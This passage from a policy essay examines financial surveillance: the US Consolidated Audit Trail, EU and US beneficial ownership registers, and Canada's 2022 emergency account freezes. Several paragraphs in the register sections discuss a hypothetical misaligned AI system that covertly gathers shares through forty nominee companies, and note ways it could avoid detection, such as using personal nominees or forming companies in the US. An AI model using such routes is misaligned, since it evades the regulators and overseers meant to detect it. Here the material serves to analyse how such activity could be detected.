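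In return, a thief who copied the CAT would get trading histories without names. An official who wanted to know who was behind a code would also have to go outside the agency and ask the broker. The broker might not know the reason for the request, but it would have a record of it that the official could not delete.

The protection is weaker when the official starts with a person instead of a code. Company directors, for example, must publish the dates, sizes and prices of their trades in their own company's shares. An official could look for the one customer ID that made those trades, then see everything else the director bought and sold, without asking a broker for a name.

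Moving the names elsewhere also creates a security risk. The Financial Information Forum warns that a reply to a single blue-sheet request can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers, linked to particular trades. If regulators send more of these requests because the CAT no longer has names, they may expose more people through an older system.

Brokers' groups have therefore proposed a new system for requesting names. A regulator would submit account identifiers, and the broker would return only the matching customer details through a secure channel. This would be safer than blue sheets and probably much faster. But if brokers' computers answered every request automatically within seconds, regulators would have almost the same power as if the names were still in the CAT. The SEC asks in the concept release whether the degree of automation affects privacy.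 It clearly does, because an official can collect fewer names when a person at the broker has to handle each request.

The remaining dispute is over the customer ID. The American Securities Association, which represents brokers and financial advisers, wants to abolish the ID because it tracks individual investors across the market. The New York Stock Exchange says its exchanges need it to do their job as regulators. In December 2025 the exchanges asked for comments on dropping the ID but did not formally propose doing so. Others in the industry warned that regulators would then send brokers many more requests. Without the ID, one investor with accounts at five brokers would again look like five investors, which would make a hidden position much easier to build.

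### Downloads and an employee's son

Most of the CAT's safeguards apply only while the data stay inside it. The plan lets regulators download data into their own systems, where the CAT's operator can no longer monitor every use directly. An exchange's own security rules must be "comparable" to the CAT's, so they can differ among more than two dozen organisations.

In 2020 the SEC proposed a solution called secure analytical workspaces. These were closed areas within the CAT's own computing environment, and the operator would have set them up and monitored them. Staff at the exchanges and FINRA would have done most of their analysis in the workspaces, and could only have used the bulk extraction tools there. Outside the workspaces, a search could have returned no more than 200,000 records. An exchange could have asked for an exception if its own environment was secure enough.

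The proposal would have made large-scale copying harder and kept the logs close to the data. It would not have stopped an authorised user from looking up an enemy's trades, which might number only a few hundred. The SEC never adopted it, and in April 2026 the agency was still asking whether the plan needed stricter controls on downloaded data.

A lapse at the SEC itself made the question more urgent. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, describes an investigation by the agency's inspector general. An SEC employee, since retired, had repeatedly opened files on an active investigation from home without authorisation or a work reason. She let her adult son look at them while she left the room. He posted a screenshot on X on May 10, 2025, and later sent other people more pictures. Federal prosecutors declined to charge either of them.

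The files came from the enforcement division's case-management system and were unrelated to the CAT. The American Securities Association nevertheless presented the incident as proof of its warnings. It pointed out that the CAT must be able to handle at least 3,000 users at once, and argued that with so many users a breach is inevitable. That figure is a capacity requirement and doesn't show how many people have access. The plan also limits what each user can see.

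The incident still shows how insiders can misuse their access. The employee needed no hacking skills, and the controls did not stop her from opening files she had no reason to see. She apparently wanted to show her son that the SEC was working on a case. A CAT user with a similar motive would find codes instead of names, which is a good argument for having removed the names.

### Who pays and who votes

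In 2016 the SEC estimated that running the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget was more than $248 million, over four times as much. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said in 2025 that the costs had "ballooned beyond belief", and Peirce counts the increase among the system's main failures.

Much of the increase came from the volume of data. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but in 2024 the CAT processed 154 trillion. Dividing each budget by the volume gives a rough comparison:

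- expected: $55.8 million ÷ 14.6 trillion ≈ $3.8 million per trillion records;
- actual: $248 million ÷ 154 trillion ≈ $1.6 million per trillion records.

By this measure, the CAT handled each record for less than half the expected cost, but it had more than ten times as many records as expected. Options quotes grew especially fast, from about 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Trading firms' computers generate most of these quotes, and few contain any information about ordinary investors. The SEC has cut costs partly by letting the exchanges keep such data for less time, and the CAT's 2026 budget fell to about $156 million.

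The way the exchanges govern the CAT made its costs harder to control. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT, even if several exchanges belong to the same company. FINRA complained that four groups of exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes, more than the two-thirds needed for the most important decisions. Brokers had to help pay for the CAT but could not vote. They sit on an advisory committee, whose advice the exchanges can ignore, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the law does not allow outsiders to vote on committees like the one that runs the CAT.

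Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association sued over an earlier plan for sharing the costs. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled for them. It held that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their entire share on to brokers, and that the SEC's economic analysis was out of date. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the court put its decision on hold so that the SEC could do a new analysis.

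The SEC approved a replacement funding plan in March 2026. The exchanges and FINRA pay one third of the fees, brokers for buyers pay another third, and brokers for sellers pay the rest. The exchanges may not create a special fee to pass their share on to their members. The brokers' fees end after March 31, 2028. Opponents have challenged the plan in the same court.

### One accountable agency or one in sole control

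Atkins signalled a more radical change in August 2026 (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*), and the SEC proposed it on November 20. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the proposal would replace Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information directly to the SEC, or to an organisation it chose. The SEC would own the system, and Congress would fund it through the agency's budget. The overhaul is meant to save more than $100 million a year. The public can comment until January 25, 2027.

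The brokers' largest trade group, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), had asked for this. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the present structure for insular decisions and cost overruns, and Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports SIFMA's support for the new plan. SIFMA's members would also stop paying the fees. FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe also favoured public funding, though Nasdaq and Cboe want all the self-regulatory organisations to have equal access to the data.

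More surprisingly, the American Securities Association welcomed the proposal while repeating its complaint that the CAT exposes Americans to warrantless government surveillance. Yet the proposal would give the government ownership of the database and leave the reporting almost unchanged.

Supporters of having one agency own the CAT have a good argument about accountability. The SEC can now blame the exchanges for a failure, the exchanges can blame the SEC's rules, and investors cannot vote out either. If one agency owned the CAT, Congress could question its chair about every breach and cut its budget if it refused to delete data. The SEC could also apply one set of security rules to everyone. If it gave fewer organisations direct access, fewer people could misuse the data.

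The exchanges also provide less protection now than one might assume. SEC staff can already query the whole database, and the exchanges have no power to demand a warrant. The SEC regulates them, so they have good reason not to challenge it over a suspicious search.

But because the exchanges own the CAT, someone outside the government runs its computers. FINRA CAT monitors the system and logs its use, including use by the SEC. If the SEC ran the CAT itself, it would keep the evidence of any misuse by its own staff. The SEC could appoint FINRA CAT to operate the new system, as SIFMA suggests, but FINRA CAT would be less independent as a contractor the SEC could replace than it is now, when it answers to 29 owners.

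Funding through Congress is a real but slow check, because legislators decide on budgets once a year and an official can search for a political opponent's trades in an afternoon. A majority that supports the president may also have little interest in asking whose trades the SEC has searched. The SEC is not entirely separate from the White House, whose budget office reviewed the April concept release before publication.

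Congress or the SEC could get the benefits of a single owner without giving that owner sole control. An inspector general or a court could hold a copy of the query logs that SEC staff cannot alter. The SEC could publish how many customer IDs its staff connected to names each year, and why. In its concept release, the SEC asks about publishing the purposes for which regulators use the data and about auditing whether they have used it properly. These measures would cost little compared with a $156 million budget, and they would not slow a search for forty companies that had all bought the same stock.

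## Registers of company owners in the EU and the United States

A broker can tell the SEC which company is behind a trading code, and a register of beneficial owners is meant to identify the person behind that company. In much of the EU, anyone could look up these owners until November 22, 2022, when the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) struck down the rule that had opened the registers to the public. The US register was never public, and the Treasury now plans to delete most of the data it collected.

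### Two requests for privacy in Luxembourg

A 2015 EU directive required each member state to keep a central register of companies' beneficial owners. Public authorities, banks and other firms that must check their customers could search it. Anyone else had to show a "legitimate interest", meaning a reason the authorities would accept for seeing the data. A 2018 amendment dropped this condition, so any member of the public could see at least an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the nature and size of the owner's stake. According to the amendment's preamble, quoted in the CJEU's *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), public access was meant to let reporters and campaigners help investigators, and to deter criminals from using companies whose owners everyone could see.

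Luxembourg wrote public access to its register of company owners into law in 2019. An owner could ask the register's administrator to hide their details, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as a disproportionate risk of kidnapping or blackmail. Zigo (2023) describes two such requests in *CJEU*. A property company asked to hide its owner, known as WM, because he often travelled for work to unstable countries with a lot of crime, and publicity might expose him and his family to kidnapping or extortion. Another company, Sovim, argued more generally that showing the public who owned it violated the owner's rights to private life and data protection. The administrator refused both requests. The companies went to the Luxembourg District Court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to rule on the EU law.

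### Why public access failed the test

The CJEU applied the EU's proportionality test, starting with how far the register intruded on owners. It found a serious interference with both rights, even though the information was about business. A stranger could use the information to build a profile of someone's wealth and of the industries, countries and firms they had invested in. According to the CJEU's *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), a potentially unlimited number of people could view the information, and anyone who copied it could keep it and pass it on.

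The court's legal adviser, Advocate General Pitruzzella, had called the interference moderate because the data were limited and not especially sensitive. According to Zigo, he would have kept public access and struck down only the words "at least", which let countries publish more data, such as home addresses. He also wanted countries to know who was consulting the register and, where necessary to protect an owner's rights, to tell the owner.

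The CJEU accepted that preventing money laundering and terrorist financing can justify even a serious interference with the owners' rights, and that public access was a suitable way to pursue that aim. But it refused to count transparency as an aim in its own right, because it considered that the principle applies mainly to public bodies, and most companies are private.

The CJEU found that public access was not strictly necessary. The 2015 rule was less intrusive because it gave access only to people with a legitimate interest. The European Commission said it had dropped that condition because "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the court held that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access. It also said that journalists and civil society organisations working against money laundering have a legitimate interest, as do people who may do business with a company. Countries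 could therefore give access to the people whose scrutiny the EU wanted without opening the registers to the general public.

The CJEU also found the directive's safeguards against abuse inadequate, although it let countries require readers to register online and exempt owners in exceptional cases. The directive required countries to make "at least" certain details public, so owners could not tell from it what else a country might publish about them.

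The judgment struck down only the general public's access. Companies still had to report their owners, and authorities and banks could still search the registers.

The reasoning is persuasive as long as the people who need the data already know what they are looking for. But the CJEU also regarded fighting money laundering as mainly a job for public authorities and firms such as banks, which is less convincing when the person to investigate runs the government. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) gives an example from 2018, when the anti-corruption group's Czech branch discovered from Slovakia's public register that the Czech prime minister was the beneficiary of a major agricultural company. The Czech government did not control that register.

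### Slow progress towards a new system

Several registers closed to the public within days of the ruling. Transparency International EU counts at least eight countries that suspended access, including for the journalists and campaigners whose interest the CJEU had just recognised. Fourteen others formally kept their registers open, but users often had to identify themselves, pay a fee or download entries one at a time. Many of these obstacles predated the judgment. Cyprus Mail's *A year after the landmark court ruling* (2023) found that member states still lacked a common approach to journalists' requests.

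The EU responded with Directive 2024/1640, which restores the legitimate interest requirement with more detailed rules. It presumes that journalists, civil society organisations and academics who work on money laundering have such an interest, as do people who may do business with the company. Officials must decide on requests for access within a fixed number of working days. Approval lasts for a set period, and other member states must recognise it.

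Countries had until July 10, 2026 to put these access rules into national law. Eighteen of the 27 had not reported doing so in full, so on September 25 the Commission sent them letters of formal notice, the first step towards suing a member state. The letters gave them two months. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found that only Austria had both passed a law and started a working system in that time. Since November 5, Austrian officials have had 12 working days to decide a request. Greece had passed a law but had not opened its access route. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, and eleven countries had taken no new step that Abbott Pugh could find.

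Some countries that received a letter still give people access to their registers. France and Luxembourg already admit some people with a legitimate interest, and Estonia still admits everyone. Teige (2026), in *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership*, points out that searching the Estonian register by a person's name can show that two apparently unrelated businesses have the same owner. Under the new rules, an owner could learn that a journalist had looked at their records, but not which journalist. That is a reasonable protection for a shopkeeper, but a minister who hides shares behind a relative could use the warning to move them before the story appears.

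### Kidnapping fears

Transparency International EU argues that opponents of open registers are "weaponising" privacy to block scrutiny. It thinks WM's fear of kidnapping was overstated because a register does not list a person's total wealth or a company's assets. Owners can usually give a work address, and many rich people publicise their own fortunes. It also argues that company ownership should be public because companies operate in public and use systems the state provides.

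These are good points about the register alone, but a kidnapper who learns from it that someone owns 60% of a company may be able to look up the company's accounts elsewhere. Transparency International EU also asserts that there is no evidence that disclosure has caused privacy problems, but a victim of blackmail or fraud may never find out where the criminal got the information. The CJEU did not decide when a danger like WM's justifies an exemption, because it had already struck down public access on Sovim's general argument.

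It may now have to. On May 29, 2026, the Luxembourg District Court sent it new questions about owners who want to hide even from journalists with a legitimate interest. The law firm BSP, which acted in the case, summarises them in an article published by Chambers (2026):

- Does an owner have to show "exceptional circumstances" beyond one of the risks listed in the law, such as blackmail or violence?
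- Can an owner claim a risk if the same information is already public somewhere else?
- Must the owner prove a specific personal danger, or is it enough to belong to a particularly vulnerable group?
- Can a risk to a state's security count as well as a risk to the owner?

The last of these matters most for the concentration of power. If harm to national security or international relations could justify an exemption, the owners of arms suppliers and of companies that do discreet work for a government would have a strong claim to one. Journalists have particular reason to examine these owners, and the government would often have its own motive to hide them.

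### Latvia's list of every shareholder

On September 3, 2026, the CJEU extended its reasoning from people who control companies to people who own only a few shares. Seventeen minority shareholders of a Latvian company had challenged a law that put lists of public limited companies' shareholders online. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), which goes by the invented name *Jautiva*, the list gave each individual's name, personal identification number and contact address, as well as every shareholder's email address and number of shares and votes. Anyone could download the data in bulk without identifying themselves.

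Latvia's Constitutional Court identified three aims for the law. The first was an open business environment that protects people who deal with companies. The CJEU thought that publishing minority shareholders' details did not seem useful for this at all. The second aim was preventing money laundering and terrorist financing, and the third was enforcing sanctions. For both, Latvia could give access only to people with a legitimate interest, and for sanctions it could also disclose only the shareholders on a sanctions list. The CJEU again found a serious interference and weak safeguards, and criticised anonymous bulk downloads in particular. The Latvian court will apply the ruling to the national law.

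The shareholders had a strong case, because someone who owns 0.01% of a company has no power over it that would justify putting their identification number on the internet. But a list like Latvia's is much better than a register of beneficial owners for finding the forty companies in the invented case. Beneficial ownership normally starts at 25%, so the cooling-equipment maker's own entry in that register would not mention any of them. A reporter who sorted a complete list of shareholders by size of holding would see forty little-known companies in a row, each with about 0.8%.

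A narrower list might keep most of that benefit. The CJEU was protecting personal data, so a country could probably still publish shares held by companies and leave out those held by individuals. The list would still reveal some personal data, because some companies carry their owner's name. The AI system could also respond by having its nominees buy shares personally, but this would be riskier for it, because nominees who hold $2 million of shares in their own names could more easily steal them.

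### A register the American public never saw

The United States had no central record of company owners when Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on January 1, 2021, overriding President Trump's veto. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023) explains that investigators had relied on commercial databases and on what banks collected from their customers. The Act required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. Owners included anyone with at least 25% of the business or with "substantial control" over it, according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026).

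The public could not search the register. FinCEN could disclose an entry only to authorised users, such as law enforcement agencies, and only under set conditions. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped to use the register to check customers.

Opponents objected mainly to the burden and to federal power. In the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*, 26 states complained that the owners of an estimated 32.6 million small businesses would have to register. They cited FinCEN's forecast that compliance would take more than 150 million hours and cost nearly $30 billion in the first two years, or roughly $900 and four to five hours per business.

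### The Eleventh Circuit's reasons

A federal judge in Alabama held that Congress had no power to pass the Corporate Transparency Act. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling on December 16, 2025, in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. The challengers had made two arguments (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*).

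The challengers argued first that the Act regulated the mere existence of companies, which is a matter for the states. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that the Act in effect banned anonymous business dealings and that Congress could reasonably conclude that such dealings, taken together, substantially affected commerce between states. Congress had found that more than two million corporations and limited liability companies are formed each year, mostly in states that do not require them to disclose their owners.

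The challengers also invoked the Fourth Amendment. The Eleventh Circuit relied on *Shultz*, the Supreme Court's 1974 decision on cash reports, and held that the government may demand limited information reasonably connected to a problem Congress has identified. It stressed that the requirement was the same for every company covered, and that officials could see the data only after making specific requests for specific reasons.

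In San Antonio, Judge Biery had refused to extend *Shultz* to everyday cash transactions. The two rulings are compatible because the name of a company's owner is a single fact that changes only occasionally, while reports on cash transactions above $200 build up a history of what someone does. The Eleventh Circuit rejected only the claim that the Act is invalid on its face, so a company for which disclosure creates a special danger, such as one that funds an unpopular cause, could still object to how the Act applies to it.

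Judges in both the EU and the United States found it easier to accept a register that only the government and approved users can search. The Luxembourg owners won because anyone could search theirs. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against the challengers because the US register was uniform and closed to the public.

### How the Treasury switched it off

The Eleventh Circuit praised the Act for leaving nothing to officials' discretion. But by the time it ruled, the Treasury had already used its discretion to exempt almost everyone. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* gives the sequence:

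| Date | What happened to the duty on US companies |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2024 | Reporting began |
| Late 2024 to February 18, 2025 | Two federal courts blocked it nationwide, until higher courts or the judges themselves put those orders on hold |
| March 2, 2025 | The Treasury announced that it would not enforce it |
| March 2025 | An interim rule removed it |
| August 14, 2026 | A final rule made the exemption permanent |

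The Treasury dropped the reporting duty 12 days after it came back into force. An interim rule cut the number of businesses covered from tens of millions to a few thousand, all formed abroad. FinCEN invited comments on the rule only after it took effect.

According to Hardy and colleagues, the Treasury Secretary determined that reports from domestic companies would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to investigators, and noted that most of the companies affected were small. FinCEN also admitted that its earlier estimates of the benefits were partly speculative. This does not show that the register was useless, because reporting had been compulsory for little more than a year, with interruptions, and investigators had barely had a chance to test it.

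The Corporate Transparency Act remains law, so a later Treasury Secretary could try to restore reporting by American companies through rulemaking. The National Small Business Association urged the Supreme Court to strike the Act down so that a future administration could not do this, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. The government replied that the new rule might have made the dispute moot, MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot* reports. On October 5, 2026, the justices declined to hear this case and a second challenge, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*.

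Three weeks later, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon to restore it immediately. The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) sets out the dispute. The Treasury relies on the Secretary's power under the Act to exempt classes of companies. The states reply that the rules exempt more than 99.9% of the entities Congress meant to cover, and so amount to a repeal of the Act. Common sense strongly supports their argument, since Congress is unlikely to have overridden a veto to create a register that the Treasury could empty on its own. Judges may still disagree, because they would have to decide how large an exemption can be before it becomes a repeal.

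FinCEN's power over definitions also affected a state register. The first version of New York's own law on limited liability companies would have put owners' names in a public database, but the legislature removed public access in 2024. The law used the federal definition of a reporting company, so when FinCEN narrowed its rule, New York's coverage shrank to companies formed outside the United States. In December 2025 Governor Hochul vetoed a bill to separate the state definition from the federal one, arguing that it would impose a burden on New York businesses that federal law did not.

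### Deleting the file

FinCEN plans a one-time deletion of US persons' data. It will look for passports and driving licences that identify someone as a US person, and it will consult the National Archives about the rules on keeping records, according to Fox Rothschild's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. It will post a notice when it has finished but will not confirm to any individual that their data are gone. According to KPMG's *CTA Beneficial Ownership Information (BOI) Reporting*, if a filing made after February 10, 2027 includes an American's details, even by mistake, FinCEN will not delete them.

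Deletion is the best protection against the data being repurposed. A new administration that wanted the names would have to collect them again, publicly, and would probably have to defend doing so in court. Outsiders would need a way to check that FinCEN, and any other agencies that had obtained copies, had deleted the data, and a notice on FinCEN's website is not enough.

The deletion may also be unlawful. The states argue that it would violate federal record-keeping rules and deprive investigators of evidence, and they have asked the court to block it while the case proceeds. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting the reports. In *Shall Be Maintained*, the blogger davidlopezkurtz objects that the Act itself requires the Treasury to keep the reports for a period after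 a company ceases to exist. The Secretary may exempt people from duties under the law, but an agency does not normally use such a power to excuse itself from a duty Congress placed on it.

Some people who usually favour law enforcement wanted to keep the register. FACT Coalition's *Senators, Law Enforcement Groups, and Transparency Advocates Condemn Final Rule* (2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties criticised the rule. The coalition campaigns for ownership transparency, so it had reason to emphasise this opposition, but police groups have practical experience tracing shell companies.

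### Who can look, and who can stop others looking

A public register reduces owners' liberty more than a closed one, because it exposes them to thieves, former partners and anyone with a grudge, and they cannot withdraw the data once it is published. A closed register protects them from these people but not from the government, which sees the same names in both systems and can combine them with tax files and bank reports. Closing the register helps protect the owner of a small printing firm from burglars, but if she prints leaflets for the opposition and fears the interior minister, the minister can still find out just as much about her.

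A public register lets citizens, foreign reporters and rival parties see the same ownership records as the police, which reduces the government's advantage. If the register is closed, citizens depend on officials to notice that a minister's cousin owns the company that won a contract, and to act on it.

Outsiders' copies of a public register also make it harder for a government to erase. The permanence of published data is a danger to owners, as the CJEU recognised. But by the time Luxembourg closed its register, the press investigation *OpenLux* had already used it to examine foreign wealth held through the country's companies, including money linked to corruption and organised crime. Transparency International EU adds that in 2020, the year after the register opened, for the first time more companies deregistered in Luxembourg than registered. It reads this as a sign that owners were avoiding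 disclosure, though 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic. No outsider could have built a comparable archive of the American register before the Treasury decided to delete most of it.

Legitimate-interest access is a reasonable compromise on privacy, but it gives governments two new kinds of influence. Officials decide who counts as a journalist or a genuine campaign group, and they learn which of them is looking into whose companies. A government that wanted to protect a friendly businessman could delay a request or warn him about it. The directive's deadlines make delay harder, and its rule that one country's approval counts in others might help a reporter whose own government is hostile. To limit what officials learn about searches, a country could have an independent body keep the search logs and show them to officials only when it finds signs of abuse.

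Neither kind of register would easily reveal a hidden AI system. In the EU or under the original American rule, the forty companies would probably have listed forty real people, each connected with only one company. An investigator would have to search the whole register for weaker links, such as a shared address, but innocent companies that use the same formation agent also share addresses. The original American rule would have made such a search hard for most agencies, because they had to make specific requests. The European rules now make it hard for outsiders, because they admit people who want to fight money laundering. Someone looking for covert AI accumulation by companies that pay their taxes and have broken no obvious law might not qualify.

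An open register with bulk downloads therefore gives outsiders the best chance of finding a network nobody suspects, but it also intrudes most on owners' privacy. Someone who mainly fears misaligned AI might prefer a closed register that the state can search in bulk, since it could include more detail without exposing owners to strangers. But then only one government could search it, and the American case shows that one department can greatly change a register without a vote in Congress. The federal register now exempts companies formed in the United States, so an AI system could stay out of it by forming its companies there.

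## Financial powers used against protesters and civil society

On February 15, 2022, the Canadian government ordered banks to stop serving people who took part in certain protests. Within days, the banks had frozen more than 250 accounts without a court order. The American systems described so far mainly let officials look at records, and their critics mostly fear political abuse but have not proved it. Canada, Turkey and India have all used financial powers against protesters, charities or critics, and people dispute whether the governments had good reason.

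### Canada's emergency order

In late January 2022, protesters drove hundreds of vehicles to Ottawa to oppose COVID-19 rules, including a new vaccination requirement for truckers crossing the border. The "Freedom Convoy" blocked streets around Parliament for about three weeks, and others blockaded border crossings. On February 14, the government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act of 1988, which no government had used before.

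New regulations banned any assembly likely to breach the peace by seriously disrupting traffic or trade, interfering with critical infrastructure or supporting serious violence. They also banned travelling to such an assembly and giving property to people taking part. The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) added the financial measures. It applied to every "designated person", meaning anyone who engaged "directly or indirectly" in one of the banned activities. Banks, credit unions, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and crowdfunding sites had to:

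- check continually whether they held a designated person's property;
- stop dealing with that property and stop providing the person with financial services;
- tell the national police or the intelligence service, without delay, about the property and any transactions involving it.

Government bodies could send the banks information in return, and nobody could sue a bank for complying.

A person became a "designated person" through their own conduct, without a decision by any judge or minister, and each bank had to work out which of its customers qualified. The definition was very wide. The Federal Court of Appeal noted in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) that the ban on giving property covered people who brought food or water to peaceful protesters while others blocked traffic. As worded, the order also required banks to freeze the accounts of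 anyone who did so.

### How the names reached the banks

In practice, the police supplied most of the names. Between February 15 and 23, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and entities, and the institutions froze about 257 accounts as a result. Some of the information was about suspects the Ontario and Ottawa police were already investigating, and some was about trucks and other vehicles in downtown Ottawa. The officer who ran the process said nobody contacted those suspects before sharing their details.

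The banks also had to find designated persons themselves, and asked the RCMP how. RCMP meeting notes show that officers told them to "leverage the news" and rely on public knowledge, including social media. The Logic's *Who, us?* reports that the RCMP also sent cryptocurrency platforms a list of addresses they could no longer deal with.

Afterwards it was hard to establish who had decided to freeze a given account. In the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency's *DEDC Committee Meeting* (2022), Isabelle Jacques, a finance ministry official, testified that the government had frozen nothing and that the decisions belonged to the banks. The banks' trade association said its members had relied on the RCMP's names but also had to make their own determinations. The RCMP said it had never given the banks a list of donors. The Federal Court of Appeal, however, held that the order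 had "effectively deputized" the banks as agents of the RCMP.

Jacques said the industry's own count was about 280 frozen financial products, including credit cards and lines of credit, worth about C$8 million in total. One payment company accounted for C$3.8 million of that, which leaves an average of about C$15,000 for each of the rest. The banks began releasing accounts on February 21, after the RCMP told them it no longer believed the people it had named were breaking the rules. The government revoked the emergency on February 23 and the banks had released every account by the next day, so no freeze under the order can have lasted much more than nine days.

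The banks could act this quickly because they already knew their customers and had software for finding suspicious transactions. Another part of the order required crowdfunding sites and payment companies that held a designated person's property to register with FINTRAC, Canada's counterpart to FinCEN. Registration normally takes about 30 days, so FINTRAC had registered none of them when the emergency ended. The government could exclude people almost overnight only by using monitoring that the banks already had in place. This is a reason to worry about Denton's proposal to prepare powers in advance for denying service to AI agents, since that preparation would also make it quick to use such powers on people.

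It is unclear how much the freezes helped to end the protests. Protesters began to leave Ottawa after the freezes started, but police also arrested 196 people there and removed 115 vehicles between February 17 and 21. The freezes did little at the border. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge, the country's busiest crossing, on February 13 with the help of an ordinary court injunction, and the crossing at Coutts, Alberta, reopened on the day the order came into force.

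### The government's defence

The government was responding to a serious crisis. Blockades had hit the country's three busiest border crossings. At Coutts, police seized 14 firearms and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder. In Ottawa, protesters and their supporters flooded emergency services with calls, and one organising group proposed a joint committee to take over government functions. The city's police chief had said there might be no policing solution.

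Jacques said the order was meant to stop the funding of illegal activity and to dissuade people from taking part. The government's lawyers argued that it was a mild measure because people could get their accounts back by going home. They said it had to apply nationwide because the participants and the money came from across the country. They also defended freezing protesters' joint accounts, whether shared with a spouse or anyone else, arguing that an exemption would have made the order easy to evade. When a committee member asked why the government had not gone to a judge, Jacques replied that under the Criminal Code only provincial courts, not the federal government, could freeze assets.

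The Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after each use. In February 2023, Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, concluded that the situation had met the legal threshold and that the measures were mostly "appropriate and effective". But he found the conclusion difficult, writing that he did not consider the factual basis "overwhelming" and that reasonable, informed people could disagree. Critical members of the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency quote this passage in the *DEDC Committee Report*. Rouleau also blamed a series of police failures and said that better preparation might have made the emergency powers unnecessary.

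Rouleau criticised the asset freezes in particular. According to Cyprus Mail's *Canada’s use of emergency powers during Freedom Convoy met threshold, commissioner says* (2023), he found that they left no room for discretion and gave people no clear way to get their assets released. According to the Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister LeBlanc* (2024), his report made 56 recommendations, including some on changes to make before anyone uses the Act again.

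Urgency is the government's best argument, and it justifies freezing accounts before a hearing, but it does not explain why there was no hearing afterwards. A telephone line to a duty judge would not have delayed any freeze, and it would have let customers challenge the mistake if a bank had wrongly identified them from a news photograph.

### What the courts decided

In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency to justify using the Act. He also ruled that the economic order violated section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people from unreasonable search or seizure. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court found decision to declare emergency fell short of Emergencies Act* reports that the government had argued there was no seizure because the money was "frozen, not taken". Mosley thought most people would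 call it a seizure if government action put the money in their account out of reach.

A unanimous three-judge panel of the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the result on January 16, 2026, but divided the order differently. It held that section 8 protects privacy, not the use of property, and that the freezes were neither a search nor a seizure because freezing an account does not in itself reveal anything about its owner.

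The government conceded that the sharing of information involved searches, and the court found them unreasonable. Banks had to pass their customers' financial details to the police or the intelligence service whenever they had "reason to believe" that someone was a designated person. This required no warrant or other independent approval, nobody had to tell the customer, and there was no way to challenge the decision later. The court found it "troubling in the extreme" that banks might have had to identify people from news reports and social media. It also cited an earlier Supreme Court ruling that a search method that catches "an inordinate number of innocent individuals" cannot be reasonable. A search of every account for hidden AI systems would have great difficulty passing that test if it produced hundreds of false flags for each correct one.

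The court considered the worst problem to be that police could receive the data without a warrant and then use it as evidence. The government had said that the order was meant only to end the blockades, but nothing in it stopped the police from repurposing the information to prosecute protesters. The court listed several safeguards that would have intruded less:

- banning the use of the data in investigations and prosecutions, or requiring a court's permission for it;
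- giving banks a reliable source of information about who was taking part;
- requiring stronger grounds for suspicion;
- requiring independent approval before anyone shared the data;
- letting people challenge what the banks and police had done.

A US court might never have reached these questions. Canadian courts recognise a reasonable expectation of privacy in financial information, but American bank customers generally have none under *Miller*.

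Canadian law still leaves open whether the government can freeze accounts without basic procedural protections. Saskatchewan's attorney general argued that freezing them this way violated the Canadian Bill of Rights, an older federal statute that protects property. The appeal court declined to decide this because Saskatchewan was only an intervener and the two men in the case whose accounts banks had frozen had not raised the point. The freezes were therefore invalid only because the emergency declaration behind them was unlawful. In a genuine emergency, a future government could fix the rules on sharing information and still argue that it may lock people out of their accounts without a hearing.

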